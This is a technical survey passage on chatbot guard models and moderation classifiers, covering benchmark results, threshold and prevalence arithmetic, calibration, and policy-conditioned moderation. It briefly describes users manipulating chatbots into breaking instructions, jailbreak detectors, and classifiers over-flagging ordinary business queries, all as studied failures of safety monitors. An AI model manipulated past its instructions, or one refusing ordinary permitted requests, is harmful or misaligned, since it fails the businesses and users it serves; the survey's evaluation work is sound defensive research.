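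Air Canada was held legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had mistakenly offered to customers. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) use the case as an example of a harm far outside the fixed categories of guard models. They tested Llama Guard 3 on 543 dialogues about business rules, and it had an F1 of 13.1 out of 100, even though they had added a category for policy violations. The dialogues were also hard because some violations spanned several turns or involved jailbreaks.

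### Sixty-eight documented failures

Past incidents can show which harms companies need to stop. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and kept 68 in which a chatbot's conversation was public and could have harmed the company behind it. They also made a corrected version of each conversation by having GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies and then editing the result, leaving the user's messages unchanged.

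Over a third of the incidents involved misinformation. In one, Meta's BlenderBot told a user that a Dutch politician was a terrorist. Replies that ignored what the user had just said made up about a tenth of the incidents. So did "operational disruption", in which a user manipulates a chatbot into breaking its instructions, for example by getting it to promise free products. The remaining categories include damage to the company's brand and familiar harms such as violence and discrimination.

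Le Jeune and colleagues ran ten moderation systems on both sets of conversations. For comparison, they also tested three general-purpose language models, the last three in the table.

| System | Failures caught (of 68) | Recall | Corrected versions flagged (of 68) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 7 | 10.3% | 0 | 0% |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 8 | 11.8% | 0 | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 35.3% | 12 | 17.6% |
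| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 42.6% | 12 | 17.6% |
| Mistral's moderation service | 29 | 42.6% | 19 | 27.9% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 48.5% | 1 | 1.5% |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 50.0% | 17 | 25.0% |
| Lakera | 38 | 55.9% | 33 | 48.5% |
| LangChain's evaluator | 47 | 69.1% | 8 | 11.8% |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 76.5% | 35 | 51.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 75.0% | 2 | 2.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 88.2% | 3 | 4.4% |
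| GPT-4o | 61 | 89.7% | 5 | 7.4% |

The false positive rates here differ from the published ones because the paper's "FPR" column gives the share of a system's flags that were wrong. For Llama Guard that is 12 of 41, or 29%. The actual false positive rate is the share of the 68 corrected conversations that were flagged, which for Llama Guard is 17.6%. Lakera's detector flagged 38 failures and 33 corrected versions, so it barely separated the two sets.

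The scoring also favoured systems that can't process conversations, such as OpenAI's and Azure's. On the failures, a flag on any message counted as a catch. On the corrected versions, only flags on the chatbot's replies counted as false positives for these systems. Flagging a harmful message from the user could therefore count as a catch but never as a false positive. For systems that judged the exchange as a whole, the same message could lead to a false positive.

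OpenAI's endpoint has low recall mostly because its categories don't cover many of the incidents. Misinformation, ignored context and operational disruption account for more than half of them, and OpenAI has no category for any of these. A company choosing a filter still needs to know that the endpoint would have stopped very few of the incidents overall. But its low recall doesn't show that it is bad at finding the hate or violence it was built to find.

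GPT-4o's result is harder to interpret because it received both RealHarm's ten hazard categories and the whole conversation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the taxonomy from that of the context. LangChain's evaluator, which also relies on a general-purpose language model but judged messages one at a time, caught 69%. This suggests that a good part of GPT-4o's lead over the guard models comes from the underlying model. A cleaner test would run GPT-4o with both the taxonomy and the earlier messages, with each alone, and with neither.

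GPT-4o also had advantages that it wouldn't have in a new product. Le Jeune and colleagues derived the hazard categories from these same incidents, so the categories were bound to fit. Many of the failures had been in the news, so the general models' training data may have included reports of them. GPT-4o might also have been less likely to flag replies it had rewritten itself, though Gemini and Claude flagged even fewer of them.

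With only 68 failures, the margins of error are wide, at roughly 6% to 22% for OpenAI's recall and 80% to 95% for GPT-4o's, but the gap between the two systems is still far too large to be chance. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating RealHarm as a quantitative benchmark. They work for Giskard, a company that sells AI testing and so benefits if customers distrust off-the-shelf filters.

### Policies from eight fields

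*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started from written policies instead of incidents. (This benchmark is separate from the guard model PolyGuard.) A software agent collected more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, and GPT-4o helped turn them into over 1,000 rules. For each rule, language models with few safety limits then wrote texts that broke it and safe texts on the same topics. This produced more than 100,000 examples, about half of them violations.

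The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for the 19 guard models tested, with averages calculated from the published results. It lists the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and the EU AI Act separately, though both belong to the "general regulation" field.

| Field | Average of 19 models | Best model | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI's current endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 63 | 89 | 84 | 59 |
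| Social media | 48 | 77 | 64 | 23 |
| Finance | 46 | 90 | 59 | 17 |
| Human resources | 43 | 83 | 38 | 8 |
| GDPR | 40 | 82 | 6 | 17 |
| Education | 39 | 80 | 34 | 7 |
| Law | 38 | 80 | 57 | 9 |
| Code generation | 35 | 64 | 39 | 0 |
| EU AI Act | 32 | 68 | 5 | 10 |

General-purpose categories probably cover cybersecurity best because requests for malware or phishing emails are requests for help with a crime, which many general taxonomies include. The code generation policies also forbid insecure programming patterns, which can look like ordinary code. The rules drawn from the EU AI Act cover subtle manipulation and bias in insurance, both of which can occur without alarming words.

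When half the examples are violations, a classifier that flags everything gets an F1 score of 67. The best model on the EU AI Act hardly beats that, and the best on code generation, the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, falls below it. Granite Guardian is still more useful than flagging everything, since its published scores imply a precision of about 86% at 51% recall.

The missing baseline also undermines one of the paper's conclusions. Kang and colleagues report that the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion version, 48.5 against 42.3, and argue that size alone doesn't guarantee better moderation. But the smaller model's precision and recall were both close to 50% in every field, which is what random guessing would achieve. It beat the larger model only because F1 penalises a classifier that rarely flags content more than one that guesses.

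Newer guard models don't always cover more. On 23 categories from Instagram's policies, average F1 rose from 29 for the first Llama Guard to 61 for Llama Guard 4. For misinformation, it rose from 5 to 69. But on the EU AI Act, F1 fell from 48 for Llama Guard 2 to 5 for Llama Guard 4, and on the GDPR it fell from 64 to 6. Meta owns Instagram, so one possible explanation is that its guard models improved on the rules that matter to its own products.

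Machines wrote all of these examples, and each violation was written to break a particular rule. Real users' messages are often less clear-cut, as the next study shows for finance.

### Ordinary questions in financial services

*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results for finance than the best score of 90, using data collected at Bloomberg, the financial information company. In four exercises, people with backgrounds in finance, security and AI engineering tried to make question-answering systems give answers prohibited by a taxonomy designed for finance. At least three annotators labelled each of the 10,400 user inputs, of which 5,898 were violations. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business queries that no filter should flag.

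The team ran four guard models twice, first with their own categories and then with descriptions of missing financial categories added to the prompt.

| Guard model | Recall, own categories | Recall, added categories | Ordinary queries flagged, own categories | Ordinary queries flagged, added categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
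| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 0% | 32.8% |

Recall was even lower on the systems' replies, at 12% or less with the original categories. Only ShieldGemma gained much from the added categories, and it then flagged a third of the ordinary queries. Gehrmann and colleagues suggest that training had tied the models to their original taxonomies. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports a similar pattern with the social network Bluesky's policy, where a guard model trained on a fixed taxonomy did worse than the general model it was built from.

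Having a matching category helped detect inputs about financial advice and transactions. Llama Guard 3, which has a category for specialised advice, caught 32% of them with its own categories, while the other three models caught 5% or less. Most of the models missed "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a popular stock market fund. The question is harmless for an investor to ask, so there is no reason for a general-purpose filter to block it.

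This may explain the contrast with Kang and colleagues' results. Their finance policies concern fraud, insider trading and money laundering, which are wrong in any setting. Llama Guard 3 caught 49% of violations of those policies but only 22% of those in Bloomberg's data. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The guard models also did poorly on "social media headline risk", a category that should have suited them because it includes violence, weapons and drugs. Using their own categories, they caught between 23% and 46% of it. Gehrmann and colleagues say that differences in definition don't explain most of the shortfall, but their own examples cast some doubt on this. The examples include questions about whether the Indian government is corrupt and who would win a cage match between two people. A general-purpose guard model that lets these through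 is arguably following its own policy correctly.

Even within finance, companies need different rules. Investment advice is part of an adviser's business, but Gehrmann and colleagues point out that a software vendor whose chatbot gives it could become a financial adviser by accident. For *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025), a set of tests for company-specific chatbot policies, a language model divided each industry into five kinds of business that would need different policies because they differ in things like their customers, regulations and data.

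Jargon hides some financial violations. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding one could mislead investors. The team trained a guard model on texts about finance, medicine and law. On 2,275 examples labelled by experts, it beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on replies. Some of that lead is probably because the training and test examples belong to the same dataset.

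Jargon can cause a classifier to miss a harm even when the policy has a category for it. Many general policies already forbid fraud, but a classifier can enforce that rule only if it recognises the request as fraud.

### Local English in Singapore

The same problem affects whole communities. Many people in Singapore speak Singlish, an English-based creole with words from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. It has its own insults. For example, "ceca", the initials of a trade agreement between Singapore and India, has become a slur for Indian people.

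Foo and Khoo (2024) built LionGuard, a classifier for Singlish, at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They collected 138,000 comments from local forums and had three language models label them. LionGuard had an AUPRC of 0.819, compared with 0.675 for OpenAI's endpoint, 0.588 for Perspective API and 0.459 for Llama Guard. A random ranking would have scored below 0.1.

Slang probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because most of the unsafe comments were in a category for rude or profane language, which OpenAI's policy doesn't cover. But the missing category can't be the full explanation either, because Perspective was built to detect that kind of language and still did worse than OpenAI's endpoint.

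LionGuard also had an advantage because it learned from labels from the same three models that labelled the test data. Foo and Khoo left out comments on which the models disagreed, which removed many of the hardest cases. People found the task difficult too. When three crowdworkers labelled each of 11,997 comments, all three agreed on whether a comment was safe only 53% of the time.

The successor study, *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), made a fairer comparison by matching every system's categories to the same six harms and ignoring flags for anything else, such as medical advice. This removed some of the policy difference. On the Singlish part of RabakBench, a local benchmark, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88.1, while six commercial and open systems scored between 55.2 and 69.6. On the Tamil part, LionGuard 2 scored 66.6, Google's Model Armor 73.4 and OpenAI's endpoint 7.4. LionGuard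 2's training data contained almost no text written entirely in Tamil.

Tan and colleagues also trained the same type of classifier on different data. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, and training on public English datasets alone gave 45.3. Adding the public datasets to the Singaporean comments raised the score only to 81.5. Language may not explain the whole 35-point gap, because the public datasets may have drawn the line between safe and unsafe differently. The Singapore government now uses LionGuard 2 in its own systems.

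### The same request in another language

Translation is a cleaner way to test the effect of language, because the request stays the same and the verdict should too. Vajjala ran five classifiers (OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two sizes of Granite Guardian) on four datasets that together covered 18 languages. All five performed unevenly across languages, and the Granite Guardian models did best overall.

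Differences in policy can't explain some of the smaller Granite Guardian's errors. It flagged the English version of a question about how to make a train crash, but labelled the question safe in Bengali, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. It also missed a question about robbing someone in the street when the user asked in Javanese or Korean.

Three of the four datasets contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier could do well on them by flagging everything. On the fourth, which includes safe prompts, both Granite Guardian models were much better at recognising unsafe prompts than safe ones. The difference was especially large in Swahili, Thai and Hindi. Part of the models' apparent strength in other languages therefore comes from flagging safe prompts as well as harmful ones.

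Many of the test labels are also doubtful. One dataset labels "Who are the people getting married?" and "What are the duties of a good wife?" as harmful prompts. Another labels a Hindi question about how to skin a chicken as "graphic material". A classifier that correctly allows these prompts is marked wrong. Such labels lower the scores in every language, but they can't explain why a classifier flags a prompt in English and misses its translation.

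Newer guard models, including some multilingual ones, haven't closed the gap. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard on hateful messages with no openly hateful words. In English, PolyGuard had an AUC of 0.87 and the larger Qwen3Guard 0.84, compared with 0.99 for human annotators. In their weakest languages, both fell to 0.54, barely better than chance. The smaller Qwen3Guard did worst in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet.

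## Why does a threshold set on a test set fail in deployment?

A classifier that covers a product's categories and languages still needs a threshold, and developers usually choose one on a test set where violations are far more common than in real traffic. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks guard models by their average F1 on three datasets. These include XSTest, where 200 of 450 prompts are unsafe, and ToxicChat, which comes from real traffic and is about 7% toxic. The share can be much lower for a single category of harm. In prompts that OpenAI sampled from its own service in 2022, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% and hateful threats in 0.017%.

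### The arithmetic of rare violations

Suppose a classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. On a test set with 1,000 violations and 1,000 allowed texts, it catches 900 violations and wrongly flags 10 allowed texts, so its precision is 98.9%. In a million prompts like those OpenAI sampled, 400 would concern self-harm. The same classifier would catch 360 of them and wrongly flag 9,996 of the other prompts. Its precision would be about 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for every real case it caught.

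For prevalence π, recall R and false positive rate F, the general formula is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) uses this formula to estimate how detectors would perform at prevalences between 1% and 10%. Under a pure prevalence shift, only π changes. The table applies the formula to a classifier with 90% recall.

| Share of violations | Where that share occurs | Precision at a 1% false positive rate | False positive rate needed for 50% precision |
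|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Balanced test set | 98.9% | 90% |
| 7.1% | ToxicChat | 87.3% | 6.9% |
| 3.4% | All violations in OpenAI's production sample | 76.0% | 3.2% |
| 0.04% | Self-harm in OpenAI's prompts | 3.5% | 0.036% |
| 0.017% | Hateful threats in OpenAI's prompts | 1.5% | 0.015% |

Most test sets are too small to show whether a classifier meets the targets in the last two rows. ToxicChat's test half has about 4,700 harmless messages, so a false positive rate of 0.036% would mean fewer than two false alarms. Even if a classifier made none, its true rate could be as high as 0.06%. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) reports recall on ToxicChat at false positive rates down to 0.01%, where 0.01% is less than one false alarm. Recall at a fixed, low false positive rate is a sensible measure for rare violations, but estimating it takes tens of thousands of harmless texts.

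*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives a measured example from outside moderation. A detector averaged 95.5% precision on two datasets where 100% and 82% of cases were genuine. On a third, where 10.5% were genuine, its precision was 18.3%. The formula predicted 17.7%, given the detector's recall on that dataset. The 95.5% average was uninformative because any detector has perfect precision on data with no negatives.

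Prevalence can also change which classifier looks best. Suppose classifier A has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and classifier B has 80% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate. On a test set with XSTest's mix of safe and unsafe prompts, A has the higher F1, at 0.94 against 0.89. If 1% of texts are violations, A's F1 falls to 0.28 and B's to 0.70.

### Harmless messages can score higher in real traffic

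The false positive rate has stayed at 1% so far, but it may change because real users' harmless messages can look different from the harmless texts in a test set. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured this for five jailbreak detectors, four of which read a chatbot's internal activity. They set each threshold on 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%, and then ran the detectors on real users' harmless messages.

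One detector wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless ToxicChat messages, depending on which of four chatbots it was monitoring. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chatbot had false positive rates above 5%. With only 200 curated prompts to set the threshold, a rate of up to about 9% could be chance, but most of the rates were higher. When the researchers set the first detector's thresholds on equally small samples of ToxicChat messages instead, its false positive rates were lower, so sample size doesn't explain the problem.

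Setting that detector's thresholds on a larger sample of real messages brought its false positive rate on new messages to between 3.2% and 5.4%. This required raising the thresholds, which can only lower recall.

Content safety classifiers may not be affected as much. But if the 1% false positive rate in the self-harm example grew by the same factor as that detector's did on ToxicChat, precision would fall from 3.5% to between 0.7% and 1.5%.

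### A misplaced threshold or a poor ranking?

A new threshold can restore performance only if the classifier still scores most violations above most allowed texts. Prevalence shift alone doesn't affect that ranking, but input shift and policy shift can.

Much of Perspective API's low recall on ToxicChat, 2.7%, came from the threshold rather than a failure to recognise toxic messages. Lin and colleagues used the recommended threshold of 0.7, at which 91% of Perspective's flags were correct. In a later test at Meta, Inan and colleagues reported an AUPRC of 0.532 for Perspective on the same benchmark, compared with about 0.1 for a random ranking.

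The two tests may not have used the same data. Lin and colleagues scored only the human-labelled messages in the test half, while Inan and colleagues don't say which split or release they used. Inan and colleagues also took the highest of Perspective's category scores for each message, and Lin and colleagues may have used a different score.

The choice of messages probably matters little for Perspective. The messages without human labels were those Perspective had scored lowest, and adding harmless messages to the bottom of a ranking doesn't change precision at any threshold above them. The other differences could matter more. OpenAI's endpoint had an AUPRC of 0.588 in Meta's test and 0.631 in one that LMSYS ran about a month later, which gives a rough idea of how much such results vary. The two Perspective figures therefore aren't points on one curve, but they are compatible, because a very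 high threshold can give low recall even when the ranking is fairly good.

The AUPRC also limits how much retuning the threshold could help. If precision falls steadily as recall rises, a rectangle with precision and recall as its sides fits under the curve, so their product can't exceed the AUPRC. For Perspective, this rules out 80% precision at 80% recall, because the product would be 0.64, which is above its AUPRC. F1 can't exceed 0.73, and a real curve would give less. That upper limit is still far above the F1 of 0.053 that Lin and colleagues measured at the recommended threshold.

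When LMSYS used a lower threshold for OpenAI's endpoint, the endpoint's F1 on ToxicChat tripled. The lower threshold explains at most about two thirds of the gap between the endpoint's original score and that of the model trained on ToxicChat. The remaining third reflects the endpoint's poorer ranking (an AUPRC of 0.631, against 0.885 for the trained model), which no threshold can correct.

Retuning the threshold sometimes helps little. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) tested Perspective on Weibo and Reddit posts about otome games, a genre of romance game. Even with the thresholds that gave the best F1 on the test labels, 0.28 for Weibo and 0.20 for Reddit, F1 was only 0.45 and 0.30. On Reddit, Perspective caught 39% of the toxic posts, and only a quarter of its flags were correct. A company that applied the 0.7 threshold to these posts would do even worse, but its main problem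 would be how Perspective ranks the posts, or a different definition of toxicity.

Raising the threshold also improves precision at the expense of much lower recall. In *Watch Your Language* (2023), Perspective's precision rose from 68% to 92% as the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9, while its recall fell from 61% to 5%. The published accuracy figures imply that about half the test texts were toxic. If only 1% had been toxic, precision at the 0.9 threshold would have been about 10%.

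### Can a company trust the scores as probabilities?

Calibration depends on prevalence, so scores that are calibrated on a test set may not be calibrated on a product's own traffic. If they were, a company could choose a threshold without a test set, such as sending a message to a human reviewer whenever the probability of a violation exceeds 20%. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test set where half the texts are violations. A text that scores 0.9 there has a 90% probability of being a violation. If only 0.04% of texts are violations, the same score means a probability of about 0.4%, and a message needs a score of 0.9996 to reach 50%.

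Studies of guard models usually apply expected calibration error (ECE) to the model's confidence in its verdict, whether that verdict is "safe" or "unsafe". The gap in each bin is then between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were correct:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of texts in bin b, and N is the total. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 texts.

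| Confidence | Texts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.091 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.116, or 11.6 points. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model is 98% confident but right only 85% of the time.

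Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models on public benchmarks. The lowest average was 14.4 points for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4 for replies, from MD-Judge. Several models gave most verdicts with more than 90% confidence, and the researchers conclude that guard models tend to be overconfident.

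ECE varied widely between the datasets behind these averages. WildGuard's was 4.4 points on one set of prompts and 33.8 on OpenAI's test set. The first Llama Guard's was 9.0 points on OpenAI's test set but 68.1 on the harmful requests in another benchmark, HarmBench. Its ECE also depended on which chatbot had written the replies, at 10.5 points for Llama 2 and 49.4 for Solar.

Classifiers can also be underconfident. On prompts disguised with jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 but an ECE of 34.9 points. An F1 that high means that at most 13% of its verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 13 of those points. The rest must come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence. A company that sent low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers would therefore have them check many that were already correct.

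*UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested six public guard models on three formats that most guard models aren't trained on. ATBench contains logs of AI agents using tools, PolicyGuardBench pairs such logs with a written policy, and DynaBench pairs dialogues with a policy. The table gives each model's expected calibration error (ECE) in points.

| Guard model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
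|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 38.9 | 32.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 49.2 | 41.4 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 35.0 | 37.6 | 15.4 |
| AgentDoG (4B) | 33.6 | 46.3 | 44.7 |
| PolicyGuard (4B) | 45.0 | 15.2 | 8.2 |
| DynaGuard | 22.0 | 45.7 | 19.4 |

Every model's ECE exceeded 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format. The smaller Qwen3Guard had an ECE of between 2 and 9 points on ordinary prompts and replies, so a good result on familiar inputs is weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones. Format may not explain the whole increase, because two of the tests also supply their own rules. A guard model that confidently applies its own policy counts as miscalibrated when the test's policy requires a different verdict.

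Pham and colleagues also tested what happens to a confidence threshold when the format changes. They set the threshold so that a guard model would decide at least 80% of cases in their development data automatically and pass on the rest for review. For a version of the model trained without a calibration step, the share decided automatically fell to between 34% and 42% on the three new formats. A company that had planned to review a fifth of its cases would have had to review 58% to 66% of them. The automatic decisions were quite accurate, with F1 scores of 80 to 88, so the threshold failed mainly by creating extra work.

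Simple corrections can improve calibration. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw outputs by a constant, which makes its confidence less extreme. Contextual calibration measures the model's bias towards "safe" or "unsafe" when the input contains no meaningful text, then removes it. Liu and colleagues found temperature scaling more useful for replies and contextual calibration more useful for prompts. Neither method changes how a guard model ranks messages from safe to unsafe, so neither can fix a poor ranking.

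Moderation services leave some of the work of setting thresholds to their customers. Mistral AI tunes its default thresholds on an internal test set, but customers who set their own must recalibrate them when the model changes. Its sample code blocks any message that scores above 0.1 for sexual content or self-harm. Whether 0.1 suits a particular product depends on the messages it receives.

### Measuring the gap on a product's own traffic

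A company can estimate recall and precision by labelling a sample of its own messages. Nearly all the messages in a simple random sample would be harmless, so it is more efficient to divide the traffic into bands by score, sample each band separately, and weight the results by the true size of each band. OpenAI sampled its production traffic in a similar way to choose training examples.

Annotators should apply the company's own policy, see as much of the conversation as the policy requires, and not know which band a message came from. The labels then reflect all three kinds of shift at once.

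Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages in a month, and its classifier flags those that score 0.5 or more. The company labels 1,800 of them.

| Score | Messages | Labelled | Violations found | Estimated violations in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more (flagged) | 4,000 | 400 | 240 | 2,400 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 16,000 | 400 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Below 0.1 | 980,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,800 | 281 | 4,980 |

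In the flagged band, 240 of the 400 labelled messages are violations, so precision is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 65%. The classifier catches an estimated 2,400 of 4,980 violations, a recall of 48%. Without the weights, the company would have divided 240 by 281 and concluded that recall was 85%.

The recall estimate is much less certain than the precision estimate because it depends on a single violation in the lowest band. One violation in 1,000 messages is consistent with a true rate from about 0.0025% to 0.56%. In a band of 980,000 messages, that means between 25 and 5,400 missed violations. Even if the other two estimates were exact, recall could be from 25% to 60%. If the company labelled 10,000 messages from this band and found 10 violations, the range would narrow to between 41% and 54%.

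ToxicChat has a similar weakness, because Lin and colleagues didn't read the messages that Perspective had scored near zero. Their trial suggested that skipping those messages would miss about 2% of toxic messages, but the trial included only 48 toxic messages, so the true figure could be as high as 11%.

The same labels can help the company choose a new threshold. At 0.1, the chatbot's classifier would flag 20,000 messages and catch an estimated 4,000 violations. Recall would rise to 80% and precision would fall to 20%. The recall estimate would still be uncertain because of the low band, with a range from 42% to 99%. If the company tries many thresholds and picks the best, it should check that threshold on a fresh sample, because the result will be partly due to luck.

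Very rare violations are harder to measure. If the million messages include 400 about self-harm and 100 of those are in the lowest band, a sample of 1,000 from that band has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The company would have to label nearly 100,000 messages to expect to find ten. It could use a second classifier to divide the band further and sample more heavily where that classifier gives higher scores. This would help if the two classifiers missed different violations, as Detoxify and OpenAI's endpoint did on WildChat. But the company would still have to sample the messages that both classifiers scored low.

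The company also has to repeat the measurement when the model, the policy or the traffic changes. A small number of checks can miss a gradual change. In *Available Guardrails*, monitoring with 2,000 checks detected a 2.5% shift in the correct answers only 11.3% of the time.

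## Does giving the classifier a written policy solve the policy mismatch?

A policy-conditioned classifier receives the product's policy p along with the content x, so its score approximates P(y|x, p). The limit that Ben-David and colleagues' bound places on a single fixed verdict therefore does not apply to it. A company that changes its rules can edit the written policy instead of collecting labels and retraining.

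A written policy helps only if the model uses it. If every training example came with the same policy, the model could ignore it and still get every label right. Developers therefore need training examples in which changing the policy changes the label.

### Switching categories off

Inan and colleagues at Meta created training examples for Llama Guard by deleting the violated categories from the prompt and changing the label to "safe". A request for an erotic story is therefore labelled unsafe when the prompt lists sexual content as a category and safe when it doesn't. They also deleted categories that a message didn't violate, keeping its label, and shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't memorise them.

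This trains a model to handle a customer switching a category off, but not to handle a category that Meta never defined or a different definition of an existing one.

On OpenAI's test set, where the two companies' policies largely overlap, switching the prompt to OpenAI's categories raised Llama Guard's AUPRC only from 0.837 to 0.847. Adding descriptions and two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872, slightly above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own classifier. Some examples were safe texts that came close to violating the policy, which helps show where OpenAI draws the line. The examples also show what OpenAI's texts look like, so part of the gain may come from reducing input shift.

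When Gehrmann and colleagues added the financial categories missing from Meta's policy to Llama Guard's prompt, the model's recall on their data fell.

### Reasoning from the policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), each model takes a policy and the content to judge, which can be a user's message, a chatbot's reply or a whole conversation. The model works through the policy in writing, then returns this reasoning with its verdict. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, and a review site to find reviews that look fake.

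The models are an open version of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning, giving it policies and content to label and rewarding it when its judgements matched those of human experts.

The table gives test results from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The gpt-oss models are the general-purpose models that OpenAI used as the starting point for the safeguard models. F1 scores in this section are out of 100.

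| Model | Correct under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 test set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss (120B) | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss (20B) | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |

The percentages look low because each model had to judge every text under several policies at once, and a text counted as correct only if every label was right. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used. If there were five and the errors were independent, 46% would mean about 86% accuracy on each. The extra training raised this score by 11 to 14 points, compared with 2 to 4 points of F1 on the two public datasets.

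These tests give little evidence of how the models would handle another company's rules. For both public datasets, OpenAI supplied policies based on its own, and for ToxicChat it used a short prompt adapted from its internal rules. A model could follow that prompt correctly and still disagree with ToxicChat's annotators. This may be one reason why ToxicChat-T5-Large, which has under a billion parameters and was trained on that dataset, still has a higher F1 of 82.2.

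OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still perform better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests considering them for more complex risks. They are also faster and cheaper to run. If some delay is acceptable, OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for new or changing harms, for nuanced subjects that small classifiers handle badly, and for companies with too few examples to train a classifier.

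### Varying the policy during training

Other developers have sought the same flexibility in smaller models, mostly by varying the policy more than Meta did.

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on contradictory examples. For each of seven kinds of harm, including hate speech and drug sales, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some harms, they also made small changes to each version, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. They then labelled texts under the different versions. The same post could violate one policy and be allowed under another, so the model couldn't get both labels right by relying on a general sense of what counts as hateful.

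Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, changed labels from safe to unsafe, the opposite of what Meta did. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the policy to forbid texts labelled as safe, either by changing a definition or by adding a category. They also deleted up to five categories at random from each policy, but when a text violated the policy, they always kept at least one category that it violated.

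The two changes worked best together. On financial rules that weren't in the training data, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with both had an F1 of 83, compared with 77 for deletion alone. With rewriting alone, the model flagged everything and scored 67, presumably because every changed label went from safe to unsafe. Repeating the original examples also gave 67, so a larger training set doesn't explain the improvement.

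In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained Roblox Guard 1.0, a model for the gaming platform Roblox, on more than 384,000 examples. Language models generated many of these examples from Roblox's own policy. The researchers kept each public dataset's original categories instead of merging them into one taxonomy, so the model learned from several policies. They also varied the order in which it gave its reasoning, verdict and category.

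DynaGuard was trained on dialogues that came with their own lists of rules. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested it on DynaBench, the benchmark from the same project, whose dialogues have about 14 rules on average and up to 91.

| Model | Test | F1 | Comparison | Were the test's rules new to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE (9B) | Hate speech policies | 91 | GPT-4o: 87 | New versions, familiar subject |
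| Liu and colleagues' model (1B) | Financial services | 83 | Llama Guard 3 (8B): 65 | Mostly new |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 (8B) | Roblox's policy | 80 | GPT-4o: 66 | No |
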